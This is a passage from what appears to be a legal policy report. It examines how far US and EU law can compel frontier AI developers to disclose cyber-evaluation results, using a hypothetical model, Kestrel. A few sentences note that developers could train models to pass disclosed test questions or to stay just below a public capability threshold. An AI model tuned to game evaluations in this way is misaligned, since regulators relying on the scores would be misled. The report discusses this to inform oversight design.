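Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications that a client makes to get legal advice, and the lawyer's replies. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), a drug company's lawyers had sent managers a questionnaire about possible bribes to foreign officials, and the tax authorities wanted the answers. The Supreme Court held that the privilege covered what employees told the lawyers so that they could advise the company. It did not cover the underlying facts, so the authorities could still ask the same employees what had happened.

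The hypothetical developer could therefore withhold an email in which its lawyer explains whether a score of 12 out of 40 creates a risk of lawsuits. But it could not make the score privileged by sending it to her. If a valid law requires a summary of the test results, the developer has to write one from the facts, even if the only existing summary is in the lawyer's memo.

The answer is less certain when the lawyer orders the test. Privilege can extend to an expert who helps a lawyer understand technical material, so a specialist's private explanation of the transcripts might qualify. A company that tests every model before release would struggle to claim privilege for the results of its standard 40 tasks, because it would have run them even without a legal question. Courts look at the purpose of a communication, but they differ on how much of that purpose has to be legal. In *In re Kellogg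 Brown & Root* (2014), the D.C. Circuit treated an internal investigation as privileged if legal advice was one of its significant purposes, even though federal rules also required the company to have a compliance programme. The Ninth Circuit looks at the primary purpose instead, so a California company takes a greater risk if it relies on a lawyer's name at the top of a test report.

A separate rule, work-product protection, covers documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. It might cover new tests that OpenAI's lawyers commissioned to defend against California's suit over the Hugging Face breach. An opponent can still get factual material by showing that it substantially needs the material and has no practical way to get the equivalent, but courts protect the lawyers' own opinions much more strongly.

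Commissioning a report through a lawyer may do little to keep it from people who sue the company. After a hacker stole customer data from Capital One, the bank's outside law firm signed an agreement for Mandiant, a security company, to investigate and report to the lawyers. Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for similar work. The bank gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without the lawsuits. A frontier developer that sends its usual evaluators' contract through a law firm could expect the same result.

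## Which parts of an evaluation report can a US law demand?

A US regulator can obtain most of an evaluation file despite privilege, trade secret protection and the Fourth Amendment. A well-drafted law could probably require the hypothetical developer to give the regulator five of the six layers in confidence, and to publish its scores and an outline of its method and safeguards. The developer's judgement of catastrophic risk is the hardest layer to demand, whether in confidence or for publication.

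These are predictions. The precedents concern carbon emissions, drug prices, pesticides and hotel registers, so a court would have to decide how far they apply to a cyber test. The main AI case to draw on, *xAI v. Bonta*, is about training data. According to Popular AI, the Ninth Circuit had not published its decision by November 28. The predictions assume a California developer, a court that follows Ninth Circuit precedent, and a statute that clearly authorises the demand.

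### The six layers

| Layer | If the developer must publish it | If only a regulator receives it | Most important precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Strong for "3 of 40", fairly strong for "12 of 40" | Strong | *Sanchez* on direct emissions; *Full Value* |
| Method | Fairly strong for an outline, weak for exact prompts and tools | Strong | The trial ruling in *xAI v. Bonta*; *Monsanto* |
| Raw transcripts | Weak | Strong | *Central Hudson*; *Morton Salt* |
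| Judgement of catastrophic risk | Weak if it is a forecast | Uncertain | *Sanchez* on climate-risk reports; *NetChoice v. Bonta* |
| Planned safeguards | Fairly strong for an outline, weak for details | Strong, except for forecasts | *X Corp. v. Bonta* |
| Access to the model | Very weak | Fairly strong | *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*; *Patel* |

The score with safeguards on, "3 of 40", resembles the direct emissions figures that survived in *Sanchez*. It is a count from the company's own operations, and it describes something people can buy. The company might object that the 40 tasks are a poor measure of danger, but the number would still be true, and the company could publish its objection next to it. The state would have a weaker case if it made the company call any model that completed more than ten tasks "dangerous", because the company would then be announcing the state's judgment, as in the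 cancer-warning cases.

The "12 of 40" score is more informative but slightly harder to demand. No customer can buy the version without safeguards, so the developer could say the score describes a laboratory tool. The state could reply that the released model still has the ability, and that customers have reason to ask what happens if someone breaks through the safeguards. *Sanchez* also helps the state, because the majority counted investors' transactions as well as customers'. A model that is unexpectedly good at hacking could expose its developer to lawsuits, which matters to investors even if the company only uses the model in-house. Judge Bennett, who dissented on this point, would not accept this argument about investors.

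An outline of the evaluation method resembles the training-data summaries that Judge Bernal declined to block. It would state the model version, the number of attempts and the human comparison, all of which are facts. The exact prompts and tools could be trade secrets and could help attackers, so a law should require companies to disclose them only to the regulator and should specify how they will be kept confidential.

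A law that required publication of the transcripts would probably fail intermediate scrutiny, because the public does not need 12 working attacks when a summary would do. A demand for confidential disclosure is much easier to defend, because the transcripts are plainly relevant to an inquiry into the test and already exist, so the developer doesn't have to compose anything. The developer could argue that the transcripts are speech, but an automated log of a hacking test contains very little of anyone's opinion. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects text that people use a language model to create, but does not give the model speech rights of its own.

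Whether a law can demand a company's statements about its safeguards depends heavily on their wording. *X Corp.* suggested that a state may require companies to disclose policies they already have. "We will filter these requests and give vetted security firms a less restricted version" describes a decision the company has made, while "Our filters will stop most attackers" is a forecast. Instead of a forecast, a law could require the company to report that its safeguards stopped nine of the 12 successful attacks in testing.

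Requiring access to the model raises the fewest speech problems. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made universities give military recruiters the same access as other employers or lose federal money. The Court reasoned that the law regulated what the schools did rather than what they said. Letting a government tester run 40 tasks on a model is similar.

A developer might still argue that the model's weights are speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely on *Bernstein*, a 1990s dispute over whether a mathematician needed a licence to export encryption software. They read it as protecting code that people write for others to read, but not the version that only a machine runs. They acknowledge that the case does not bind other courts. Even if weights are speech, a confidential test would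 not require the company to publish them.

Property law is a more serious obstacle. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court made an exception for health and safety inspections that come with a permit or licence. *Cedar Point* may not apply to a secure connection, because it involves no physical entry. An order to give the state a copy of the weights would be riskier, and an order to open the unguarded model to the public would give the developer a strong claim for compensation. As with other demands for company records, the developer should also get a chance to object before it faces a penalty.

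### Is a catastrophic-risk assessment like a climate-risk report?

Suppose the developer's assessment concludes that the model would help a skilled attacker work faster but would not enable a novice to carry out an attack, so the risk of catastrophe is low. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of assessments like this. If that duty is like the climate-risk reporting requirement that failed in *Sanchez*, part of SB 53 is vulnerable to a similar legal challenge.

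The developer has a good argument that an estimate of a model's risk is like the climate reports. Those reports called for predictions and value judgements, which companies had to make within a framework set by the state, as Morrison Foerster points out. Nobody can calculate from 12 completed tasks how likely a model is to contribute to 50 deaths, because that depends on who gets hold of the model, how well hospitals and power companies defend their networks, and what rival models can do.

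The subject is also contested, and the developer could quote California's own experts to show it. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, experts disagree about how likely severe AI harms are, and there is no rigorous science of AI evaluation yet. A company that regards AI catastrophe as science fiction would still have to write about it using the state's categories. The developer could add that the court wanted California to try encouraging voluntary climate reports first, and that frontier developers already publish a good deal voluntarily.

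California's best reply starts with the developer's control over its own framework. SB 53 lists topics and defines catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses its own tests and thresholds. The climate reports had to follow the recommendations of an international task force on climate-related financial disclosures, according to National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026). If the invented developer had set its limit at 20 tasks, "The model completed 12, so we concluded that it was below our limit" would describe things that have already happened. The company ran a test, compared the result with its own limit, and reached a conclusion that it used when deciding whether to release the model. The climate reports also covered how a worldwide problem might affect a company, whereas SB 53 covers what the company's own product might do to other people.

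The argument about the company's own product works well for "12 of 40", which the developer measured in its own laboratory, but much less well for a forecast of what attackers will do with the model. National Law Review's *Not Being an Ostrich Does Not Mean You Have to Crow* explains that the third-party emissions disclosures that failed in *Sanchez* could include emissions from customers' use of the products a company sells. Petrol is an oil company's own product, but the court still treated what happens when drivers burn it as other people's conduct. A criminal who uses a released model to attack a hospital is also a third party.

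The point about the company's own framework also has a weakness, because the law requires the framework. A developer that would otherwise never have formed an opinion on catastrophic risk must form one and publish a summary of it.

If a court applied strict scrutiny, California would have a stronger case than it did on climate risk. Preventing mass deaths is among the most compelling state interests. In the climate case, the court thought the state could estimate third-party emissions itself. With AI, the state could reproduce the "3 of 40" result through ordinary paid access, but it would need the developer's help to find the "12 of 40" result. The state would still need evidence that voluntary reports leave out important findings.

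A court would probably treat test results differently from forecasts. Requiring a company to summarize what it tested, what it found and how that compared with its own limit looks defensible. Requiring it to publish a prediction of catastrophe looks harder to defend, because that is too similar to the climate reports. SB 53 doesn't define "summary", so a court could read it as requiring only the results. But if a company can comply with one sentence about its threshold, the law is easier to defend partly because the public learns so little from the disclosure.

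After *NetChoice*, confidentiality would not necessarily save a forecast, so California's internal-use summaries could face the same problem if OES expected predictions in them.

### Disclosing a test and running one

SB 53 lets developers choose which tests to run. A law that instead required every frontier developer to run a cyber test with the model's safeguards turned off before release would regulate what the company does, much as other laws require crash tests for cars and clinical trials for drugs. The First Amendment would be little obstacle to the testing requirement, though it would still apply to a duty to report the results.

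Corporate law also distinguishes a duty to know from a duty to disclose. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, expect directors to set up systems that alert them to serious compliance risks. *Not Being an Ostrich* concludes that the law can require a board to know things that the government cannot require the company to say. That conclusion supports the principle behind a duty to test, but the directors' duty would not create one for frontier models. It concerns oversight of the company and does not require specific tests, such as a set of 40 cyber-attack tasks.

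A duty to report a result such as "12 of 40" raises much the same legal issues whether the test was compulsory or voluntary. If it was compulsory, the developer can also object that the state chose the question. That objection is weak if the question is whether a model can break into a simulated network. It would be much stronger if the state made developers measure and publish how often their models gave "harmful" answers about immigration, because developers would then be grading lawful speech by the state's standard, as in *NetChoice*. Tests of dangerous abilities are therefore legally safer to require than tests of opinions.

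A federal agency would also need clear authority from Congress, which courts expect under the major questions doctrine when an agency makes decisions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that approval rules for AI models would need new legislation, and a general duty to test could face the same objection if an agency based it on the Defense Production Act. They also warn that rulemaking may be too slow for AI. If a regulation fixed the 40 tasks, a model released two years later might complete all of them, and the test would no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a very dangerous one. A statute could let an agency update the tasks quickly, but developers would need enough notice to know what they must run.

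A less burdensome option between the two duties is to make developers state whether they ran a particular test, without making them run it. The invented developer would answer yes or no to "Did you test the model's cyber abilities with its safeguards off?" The answer is a fact about the company's own conduct. A regulator who sees "no" would know what to ask next, though not what the missing test would have found. The burden is much lighter than that of the notice for unlicensed pregnancy centres that failed in *NIFLA*, which a developer could raise as a comparison. The developer would add one word to a report it already has to write, whereas the centres had to include a government statement in every advertisement.

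### What safer drafting costs

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, to connect disclosures to AI products and how companies develop or use them, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. They published this advice five months before *Sanchez*, and the decision fits it well. It is good legal advice, but following any part of it can leave the regulator with less information.

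If a law asks only for facts, the regulator does not get the developer's reasoning and might treat two models with similar scores, such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as equally dangerous. The law can recover some of this reasoning by asking for more facts, such as what threshold the company set and when, how skilled humans did on the same tasks, and whether anyone on the testing team formally objected to the conclusion. The regulator then needs staff who can draw their own conclusions, which a small state office may not have.

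A narrow link to products on sale would leave out models that a company uses only in-house, and perhaps the unguarded version that completed 12 tasks. Sokhansanj and Arnold's wording is broader, since it includes how companies develop their products. Legislators should use that breadth to cover "tests conducted while developing the model", which would include both scores, because a law that covers "the performance of the released product" may reach only "3 of 40".

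Letting companies decide how to frame their results makes their reports hard to compare. If one developer reports that its model completed 12 of 40 tasks and another reports 30 of 100, both score 30%, but the second set of tasks may be far harder. A state can reduce this problem without compelling companies to express an opinion by standardising how they describe their tests, for instance by requiring them to state the number of attempts and the tools the model had. To make the scores themselves comparable, the state would have to require every developer to run the same tasks, which would bring in the difficulties of a duty to test.

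This advice is about public disclosure, and legislators need not apply all of it to confidential reports. The public could get the scores and an outline of the method, and the regulator could also get the transcripts and the company's existing risk assessment. Demanding an existing assessment is safer than requiring the company to write a new one, because the existing one is a business record. However, employees who know officials will read their assessments may write less candidly or put less in writing.

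Mark and Scher study a much stronger intervention, in which a developer needs the government's approval before it trains or releases a model. They think courts could uphold this requirement even if the First Amendment protects AI models, as long as the law gives developers enough procedural protection. Developers would then submit their results to get approval, as Monsanto did when it applied to sell a pesticide, so the regulator could ask for all six layers as part of the application.

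A licensing law would be the most useful arrangement for a regulator and the hardest to build. Officials would have to decide on each model quickly, and a developer refused a licence could sue. The government also cannot use a licence to compel statements unrelated to safety. Mark and Scher call approval rules sound policy, so they are not neutral about whether such rules would survive in court. Their view that the First Amendment does not protect weights also rests on fairly thin precedent. Their paper is more useful as a guide to the lawsuits a licensing law would face than as evidence that the government would win them.

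Sokhansanj and Arnold also warn that a court ruling against a badly designed law may become a precedent against better laws. Legislators can limit that danger by putting the duty to report scores and the duty to assess catastrophic risk in separate sections, each of which can work without the other. Separate sections would help a state in a dispute like the one California now faces over its emissions rules, and the regulator would still get the same information.

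## Once a government holds the results, who else can obtain them?

Suppose the developer has given a regulator its whole file, including the model's "12 of 40" score without safeguards. A journalist, a competitor, a hospital that uses the model or a foreign government might want to see it. In the United States, the Constitution gives outsiders almost no right to the file, so they depend on statutes that let officials withhold most of it. Europe recognises a stronger right of access but allows many of the same exceptions.

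### A right to receive information, but only from a willing speaker

The First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Post Office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), it held that a state could not punish a man for having obscene films at home, partly because he had a right to receive information and ideas. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), consumers won the right to see drug prices that pharmacists were willing to advertise.

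Readers could rely on these cases if the developer wanted to publish its score of "12 of 40" and the government forbade it, but the cases are little help when an agency holds the score and wants to keep it secret.

In *Houchins v. KQED* (1978), a California sheriff refused to let a television station into the part of a jail where a prisoner had killed himself. He later offered public tours, but they left out that part of the jail and banned cameras. The Supreme Court ruled for the sheriff 4–3. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the First Amendment gives nobody a general right to information the government controls, and quoted Justice Potter Stewart's remark that the Constitution is "neither a Freedom of Information Act nor an Official Secrets Act". He thought legislatures should decide what officials must release, to whom and when, because judges had no standards for deciding it.

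Only two other justices joined Burger's opinion, but the whole Court endorsed the same rule in *McBurney v. Young* (2013). Virginia let only its citizens use its public-records law, and two men from other states challenged the restriction and lost. A state could therefore refuse nonresidents' requests for its AI reports even if it let residents see them.

Courtrooms are the main exception. In *Richmond Newspapers v. Virginia* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the public has a right to attend criminal trials. In later cases, courts have asked whether a type of proceeding has traditionally been open and whether openness helps it work. A government's AI tests would not meet the tradition requirement, because governments have hardly any history of running them in public. But if California used OpenAI's test results as evidence in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, the public would have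 a good claim to see them. Documents that the two sides only exchange before trial do not become public in the same way.

Critics of *Houchins* argue that people cannot govern themselves if officials choose what voters know. Justice John Paul Stevens made a version of this argument in his dissent, and Justice William Brennan developed it in *Richmond Newspapers*. The argument is strong when applied to AI, because voters need to know what the government found about a dangerous model to judge how it handles that model. Burger's worry about standards is also real, since almost any government record could help a voter, including the plans for a nuclear weapon. The Court left the problem to statute.

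### Following one request through the Freedom of Information Act

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, anyone can ask a federal agency for a record without giving a reason. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, explains that an agency can refuse only under one of nine exemptions.

Suppose the hypothetical developer's model is called Kestrel. CAISI ran the same 40 tasks on Kestrel before release, under its agreement with the company, and got the same scores. A journalist asks NIST for "CAISI's evaluation of Kestrel".

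FOIA covers records that an agency has, not records it could have asked for. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the raw data of government-funded diabetes researchers fell outside the law because the agency had never taken a copy. If CAISI's staff read the developer's transcripts over a secure connection and saved nothing, the journalist could not get them through FOIA, though CAISI's own report would be an agency record.

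NIST normally has 20 working days to answer a FOIA request, but many agencies take far longer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports a record 1.7 million federal requests in fiscal year 2025 and a record backlog. A simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average. Several newer models may have replaced Kestrel by the time the journalist gets an answer.

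Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act lets NIST withhold information that has been properly classified because its release could damage national security. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities, so future evaluations may fall under this exemption more often. Judges can review a classification, but they usually defer to officials who explain the danger in reasonable detail.

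**Other secrecy statutes (Exemption 3).** Exemption 3 covers the many kinds of information that Congress has protected in separate laws. The Department of Justice keeps a list of the laws that courts have accepted and marks those on which courts disagree. One protects information about the activities of the National Security Agency (NSA). If the NSA, rather than CAISI, tested Kestrel, the journalist would have almost no chance of getting the results. Another law applies to cooperative research agreements between federal laboratories and companies. If CAISI's agreement takes that form, NIST can protect commercially sensitive results for up to five years, even if its own staff produced them.

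**Confidential business information (Exemption 4).** The leading case is *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each shop received through the food stamp programme. Lower courts had long treated business information as confidential only if releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm or, in some cases, make it harder for the government to get such information. The newspaper won under that test.

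The Supreme Court rejected the test by six votes to three, so the developer no longer has to prove that a competitor could profit from a result such as "12 of 40". The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private too. It did not decide whether the promise is essential. Justice Stephen Breyer would still have required genuine harm.

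The journalist could still argue that the score is not private if the developer has published it. The journalist could also point out that the exemption covers only information "obtained from a person" outside the federal government, whereas CAISI measured Kestrel's score itself. In 2010, a federal appeals court in New York relied on this wording when it ordered the release of records about the Federal Reserve's emergency loans, because the Reserve Banks had generated the information by making the loans. NIST could answer that the score reveals something about a product the company lent CAISI in confidence. A court could reasonably rule for either side.

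The journalist's last argument relies on a 2016 amendment that requires an agency to reasonably foresee harm from releasing a record before withholding it. The Supreme Court did not apply the amendment in *Argus Leader* because the newspaper's request predated it. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), which concerned trial data for a muscular dystrophy drug, the federal appeals court in New York held that the harm must be to the company's commercial or financial interests. The drug company met that standard. A developer could probably meet it for a secret test method, but would have more trouble with a score alone, unless customers' alarm at the score counts as commercial harm.

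| What CAISI's file on Kestrel contains | Best reason to withhold it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "3 of 40", which the developer has published | Exemption 1, if CAISI's own test is classified | Release, if it is not |
| "12 of 40", which the developer has not published | Exemption 1 or 4 | Uncertain |
| Prompts and tools borrowed from the developer | Exemption 4 | Withheld |
| Transcripts of the 12 successful attacks | Exemption 1 if classified, otherwise 3 or 4 | Withheld |
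| CAISI's advice to officials about the release | Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberation | Mostly withheld |

NIST must release any part of the file it can reasonably separate from the secret parts. If it refuses, the journalist can sue. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado has summarised the rules that favour her: the judge reviews the refusal from scratch, reads the exemptions narrowly, and makes the agency justify its decision. If NIST decides to release the file, it normally has to warn the developer, who can sue to stop the release.

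### What real requesters have received

No reported records request seems to have forced CAISI to release an evaluation. In March 2025, Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group, asked NIST for messages between its AI Safety Institute (CAISI's earlier name) and outside members of the institute's research consortium. The group wanted messages mentioning terms such as "misinformation" and "harmful bias", so even a complete answer would not have tested whether evaluation results are exempt from disclosure.

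Until mid-2026, the public could read some of CAISI's results without requesting them. Senator Budd, a Republican, praised CAISI's published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Anyone can download those models, so CAISI did not need the company to give it confidential access. But in June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they carried out the new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Budd asked the officials to let CAISI publish where possible. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader.

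The best-documented request concerns the rules for testing. In early August the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, but CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official would not give details. On August 7, Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the complete text. According to a court filing by Protect Democracy (2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The nonprofit sued on September 1 and later narrowed its request.

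On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite a September agreement with the nonprofit. Officials could use many of the government's reasons against a request for evaluation results.

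The main record is a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government says it is classified, but Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes an official who said in August that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone". A judge should ask about this discrepancy. The official may have been speaking loosely, or only part of the document may be classified. The government may also have classified it after someone requested it, which agencies can sometimes do under stricter rules.

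The government also cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information that companies share with officials about cyber threats and defensive measures. That law would suit a report of a software flaw much better than rules that officials wrote themselves. Exemption 5, which covers internal deliberation, also looks weak if the document is the final policy and officials have shown it to companies. It is stronger if the July 31 version was still a draft or part of the president's decision-making.

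In another 28 records, mostly emails, the government tells AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The government says it derived these names from the companies' confidential customer lists. This is a reasonable argument under *Argus Leader*, since companies often keep such lists private. The journalist's argument about CAISI's score also applies here, because the government may have produced the information itself by deciding whom to approve. The remaining record is a draft executive order, and withholding it is a more ordinary use of Exemption 5. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims by November 6.

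Congress has better access than the public because FOIA gives agencies no authority to withhold information from it. In practice, this right belongs to Congress as a body and to its committees, while individual members often have to rely on persuasion. Congress asked in August why CAISI's reports had stopped, according to Gestión's *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa*.

### Confidentiality written into reporting laws

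FOIA usually makes an agency defend each thing it withholds. Many reporting laws protect whole categories of information in advance.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used to collect safety results in 2024, protects information if the president considers it confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment. The government may publish it only if the president decides that secrecy would be against the interest of national defense. An official who leaks it faces the same maximum penalties as a company that withholds it. Revoking the 2023 executive order did not remove this protection from results the Commerce Department already held.

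SB 53 exempts three kinds of report from California's public-records law: critical safety incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and whistleblower reports. A journalist who asked the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) for a developer's internal-use summary would get nothing, not even a paragraph that contained no secrets. The public still gets the developer's transparency report and OES's annual summary of incidents.

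The law is especially strict about internal-use summaries. OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. It may pass incident and whistleblower reports to other parts of government, but that permission does not cover these summaries. If a summary showed that an unreleased model could break into power companies' systems, OES might be unsure whether it could warn federal cyber experts.

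Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because the federal government would lead the response to a serious national security threat and most states lack the expertise. They argue that the burden on the company is about the same however many officials read its report, so restricting it to one state office wastes most of its value. This is a good argument for sharing the report with people who can act on it, but each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. A sensible amendment would let OES share these summaries with named federal agencies that promise the same protection.

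### Access in Europe

Article 42 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights establishes a right of access to documents. Regulation 1049/2001 lets any EU citizen or resident ask the Commission for a document, including one it received from a company. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer. If the request fails, the requester can ask the Commission to reconsider, and then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

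Suppose a journalist in Lisbon asks for the Model Report on Kestrel that the developer sent to the AI Office. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and the effectiveness of investigations, to request only the data they strictly need, and to delete it once they no longer need it. Regulation 1049/2001 has matching exceptions for commercial interests and investigations, but they do not apply if there is an "overriding public interest in disclosure". FOIA's Exemption 4 has no such override, so an American journalist could not make that argument. The Regulation's exceptions for public security and defence also have no override, and the transcripts of 12 working attacks could easily fall under them.

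The EU courts have been fairly willing to let regulators release safety data. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the Court of Justice let the European Medicines Agency publish a redacted clinical study report on a muscular dystrophy drug. The company wanted the entire report presumed confidential, but the Court required it to explain how releasing particular passages would harm it. In *Seife v. FDA*, a US court kept trial data on a drug for the same disease secret, partly because the American regulator, unlike the European one, didn't want to publish. The European case would still help the journalist in Lisbon resist a blanket claim that all of Kestrel's results are trade secrets.

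The Commission would have a stronger case for refusing access while an investigation is open. The Court of Justice lets it presume, without examining each document, that releasing the documents in a cartel file would harm the investigation. The Commission would probably ask for the same presumption in AI cases.

European human rights law has also moved beyond *Houchins*. In *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016), a nonprofit suspected that police kept choosing the same lawyers to defend poor suspects. It asked police departments for the lawyers' names and how often each was appointed, and two departments refused. The European Court of Human Rights held by 15 votes to two that Hungary had violated the nonprofit's freedom of expression. When a state refuses such a request, the court considers:

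- whether the requester needs the information to contribute to public debate;
- whether the information is of public interest;
- whether the requester acts as a watchdog, as journalists, researchers and campaign groups do;
- whether the information is ready and available.

These criteria partly answer Burger's objection that judges would have no standards to apply. A journalist who asked the UK AI Security Institute for an existing score would have a good case that she meets all four. The institute could still refuse if secrecy was necessary, for instance to protect national security or information received in confidence. The judgement entitles the journalist to have her interest weighed, but does not guarantee that she will see the score. It binds the United Kingdom and other members of the Council of Europe, but not the EU.

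### Sharing between governments

A foreign government can often learn more from a regulator than a journalist can. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU countries exchange confidential information with foreign regulators with whom they have an agreement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. Under such an agreement, the AI Office could tell American officials what it had learned about Kestrel, even if no American law required the developer to report it at home. Arnold and Llerena encourage the United States to make such agreements with its allies.

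If a European regulator shared a developer's evaluation results with the US government, the developer might object that it now had to answer to a regulator it had not disclosed them to. The US government would have to protect the results from Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests, perhaps by classifying them. A sharing agreement should therefore cover what each side's access laws allow, as well as who may read the results.

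Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the White House asked both companies to let US officials test new models before the UK institute did. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that only US organisations had access to the model.

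The United States has some reason to repair its own systems before describing their weaknesses abroad, but the delay leaves British hospitals and banks exposed for longer if they use the same vulnerable software. It also means that fewer experts can check the American findings before the model goes on sale.

### Should the testing rules be secret too?

The White House has argued that parts of its evaluation process need to stay secret and that national security tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*. The argument is convincing for the test questions, because if they were disclosed, developers could train a model to pass them and attackers could learn which weaknesses interest the government.

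Confidentiality can also make companies more forthcoming. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., let the regulator withhold an industry group's reports on safety problems at nuclear plants. The group had collected candid accounts of the problems and given the regulator its reports on condition that they stay private. The court reasoned that companies would stop volunteering information if the government published what they normally keep private.

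The hypothetical developer faces much the same choice. If CAISI can keep the results confidential, the company risks little by offering the version without safeguards. If the results will become public, it may offer only the finished product, and CAISI will learn only the "3 of 40" result. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing summaries of how companies use their models internally, with sensitive details removed, and sending those details to regulators and trusted outsiders through secure channels. The argument for confidentiality is weaker when the law compels disclosure, but confidentiality can still affect how much explanation the company adds.

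None of this justifies hiding the rules themselves. Publishing the length of a review, for example, gives companies little reason to disclose less to CAISI. Secret rules can also discourage cooperation. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company that the White House had not briefed might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

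Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the government. Suppose CAISI finds that Kestrel completes 12 of 40 attacks, and officials let the developer release it. The public could not tell whether officials had good evidence that the safeguards work or were doing a favour for a friendly company. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the administration has not earned blind trust, because it has used its regulatory power to set companies against each other and has retaliated against AI companies. Protect Democracy is suing the government and chooses its examples accordingly, but secrecy would be a problem even under an honest administration, because careful regulators also make mistakes that outsiders might notice.

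Officials at CAISI, which the administration now calls CAISSI, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The request doesn't prove that anyone changed a result, but it makes concerns about political pressure on CAISI's results harder to dismiss. If CAISI still published its assessments, outside researchers could compare them with their own tests and look for signs of pressure.

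OpenAI and two independent groups published detailed accounts of the Hugging Face breach within about six weeks. Protect Democracy points out that outside evaluators cannot tell whether the government tests for failures like that one. They may therefore be duplicating the government's work or missing a gap that everyone assumes the government has covered.

De Mooy (2026) suggests a workable division in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, an article about the framework.

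Export-control rules have long listed the technical thresholds that trigger a licence, such as encryption key length, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could do the same for AI by announcing which abilities trigger a review and keeping the test questions secret. A developer could try to train its model to stay just below a public threshold, so De Mooy would pair the threshold with dangerous-capability tests and let officials update it.

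She would also have the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If it reported that it had reviewed nine models, restricted two and taken 24 days on average, an attacker would learn nothing useful, but Congress could see whether reviews were running past the 30 days in the executive order, and companies could see whether restrictions were rare.

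However, yearly figures would not show that officials had misjudged Kestrel. Someone outside the chain of command, not necessarily a journalist, would have to read the file. An inspector general or a congressional committee could confidentially examine both scores and the reasons for the decision, then tell the public whether the decision followed the published rules.

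## Do reporting duties give regulators results they can rely on?

An inspector general who reads the file on Kestrel can judge the release decision only if the file is accurate and complete. The evidence so far gives regulators little reason to assume that such files are. Many developers describe their testing so vaguely that nobody could prove they had departed from the description, and even an honestly reported score can support several conclusions. Most of this evidence comes from published company documents. Researchers cannot see what companies send to regulators in confidence, which may be better or worse.

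### What developers put in writing

Under SB 53, a developer's own framework largely determines which tests the developer must run and summarise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies for the nonprofit SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it never mentioned and 100% if its treatment was exemplary.

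The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The researchers chose a demanding standard and expected low scores from a young industry. But they calculated that a company adopting the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could do far better by copying their competitors.

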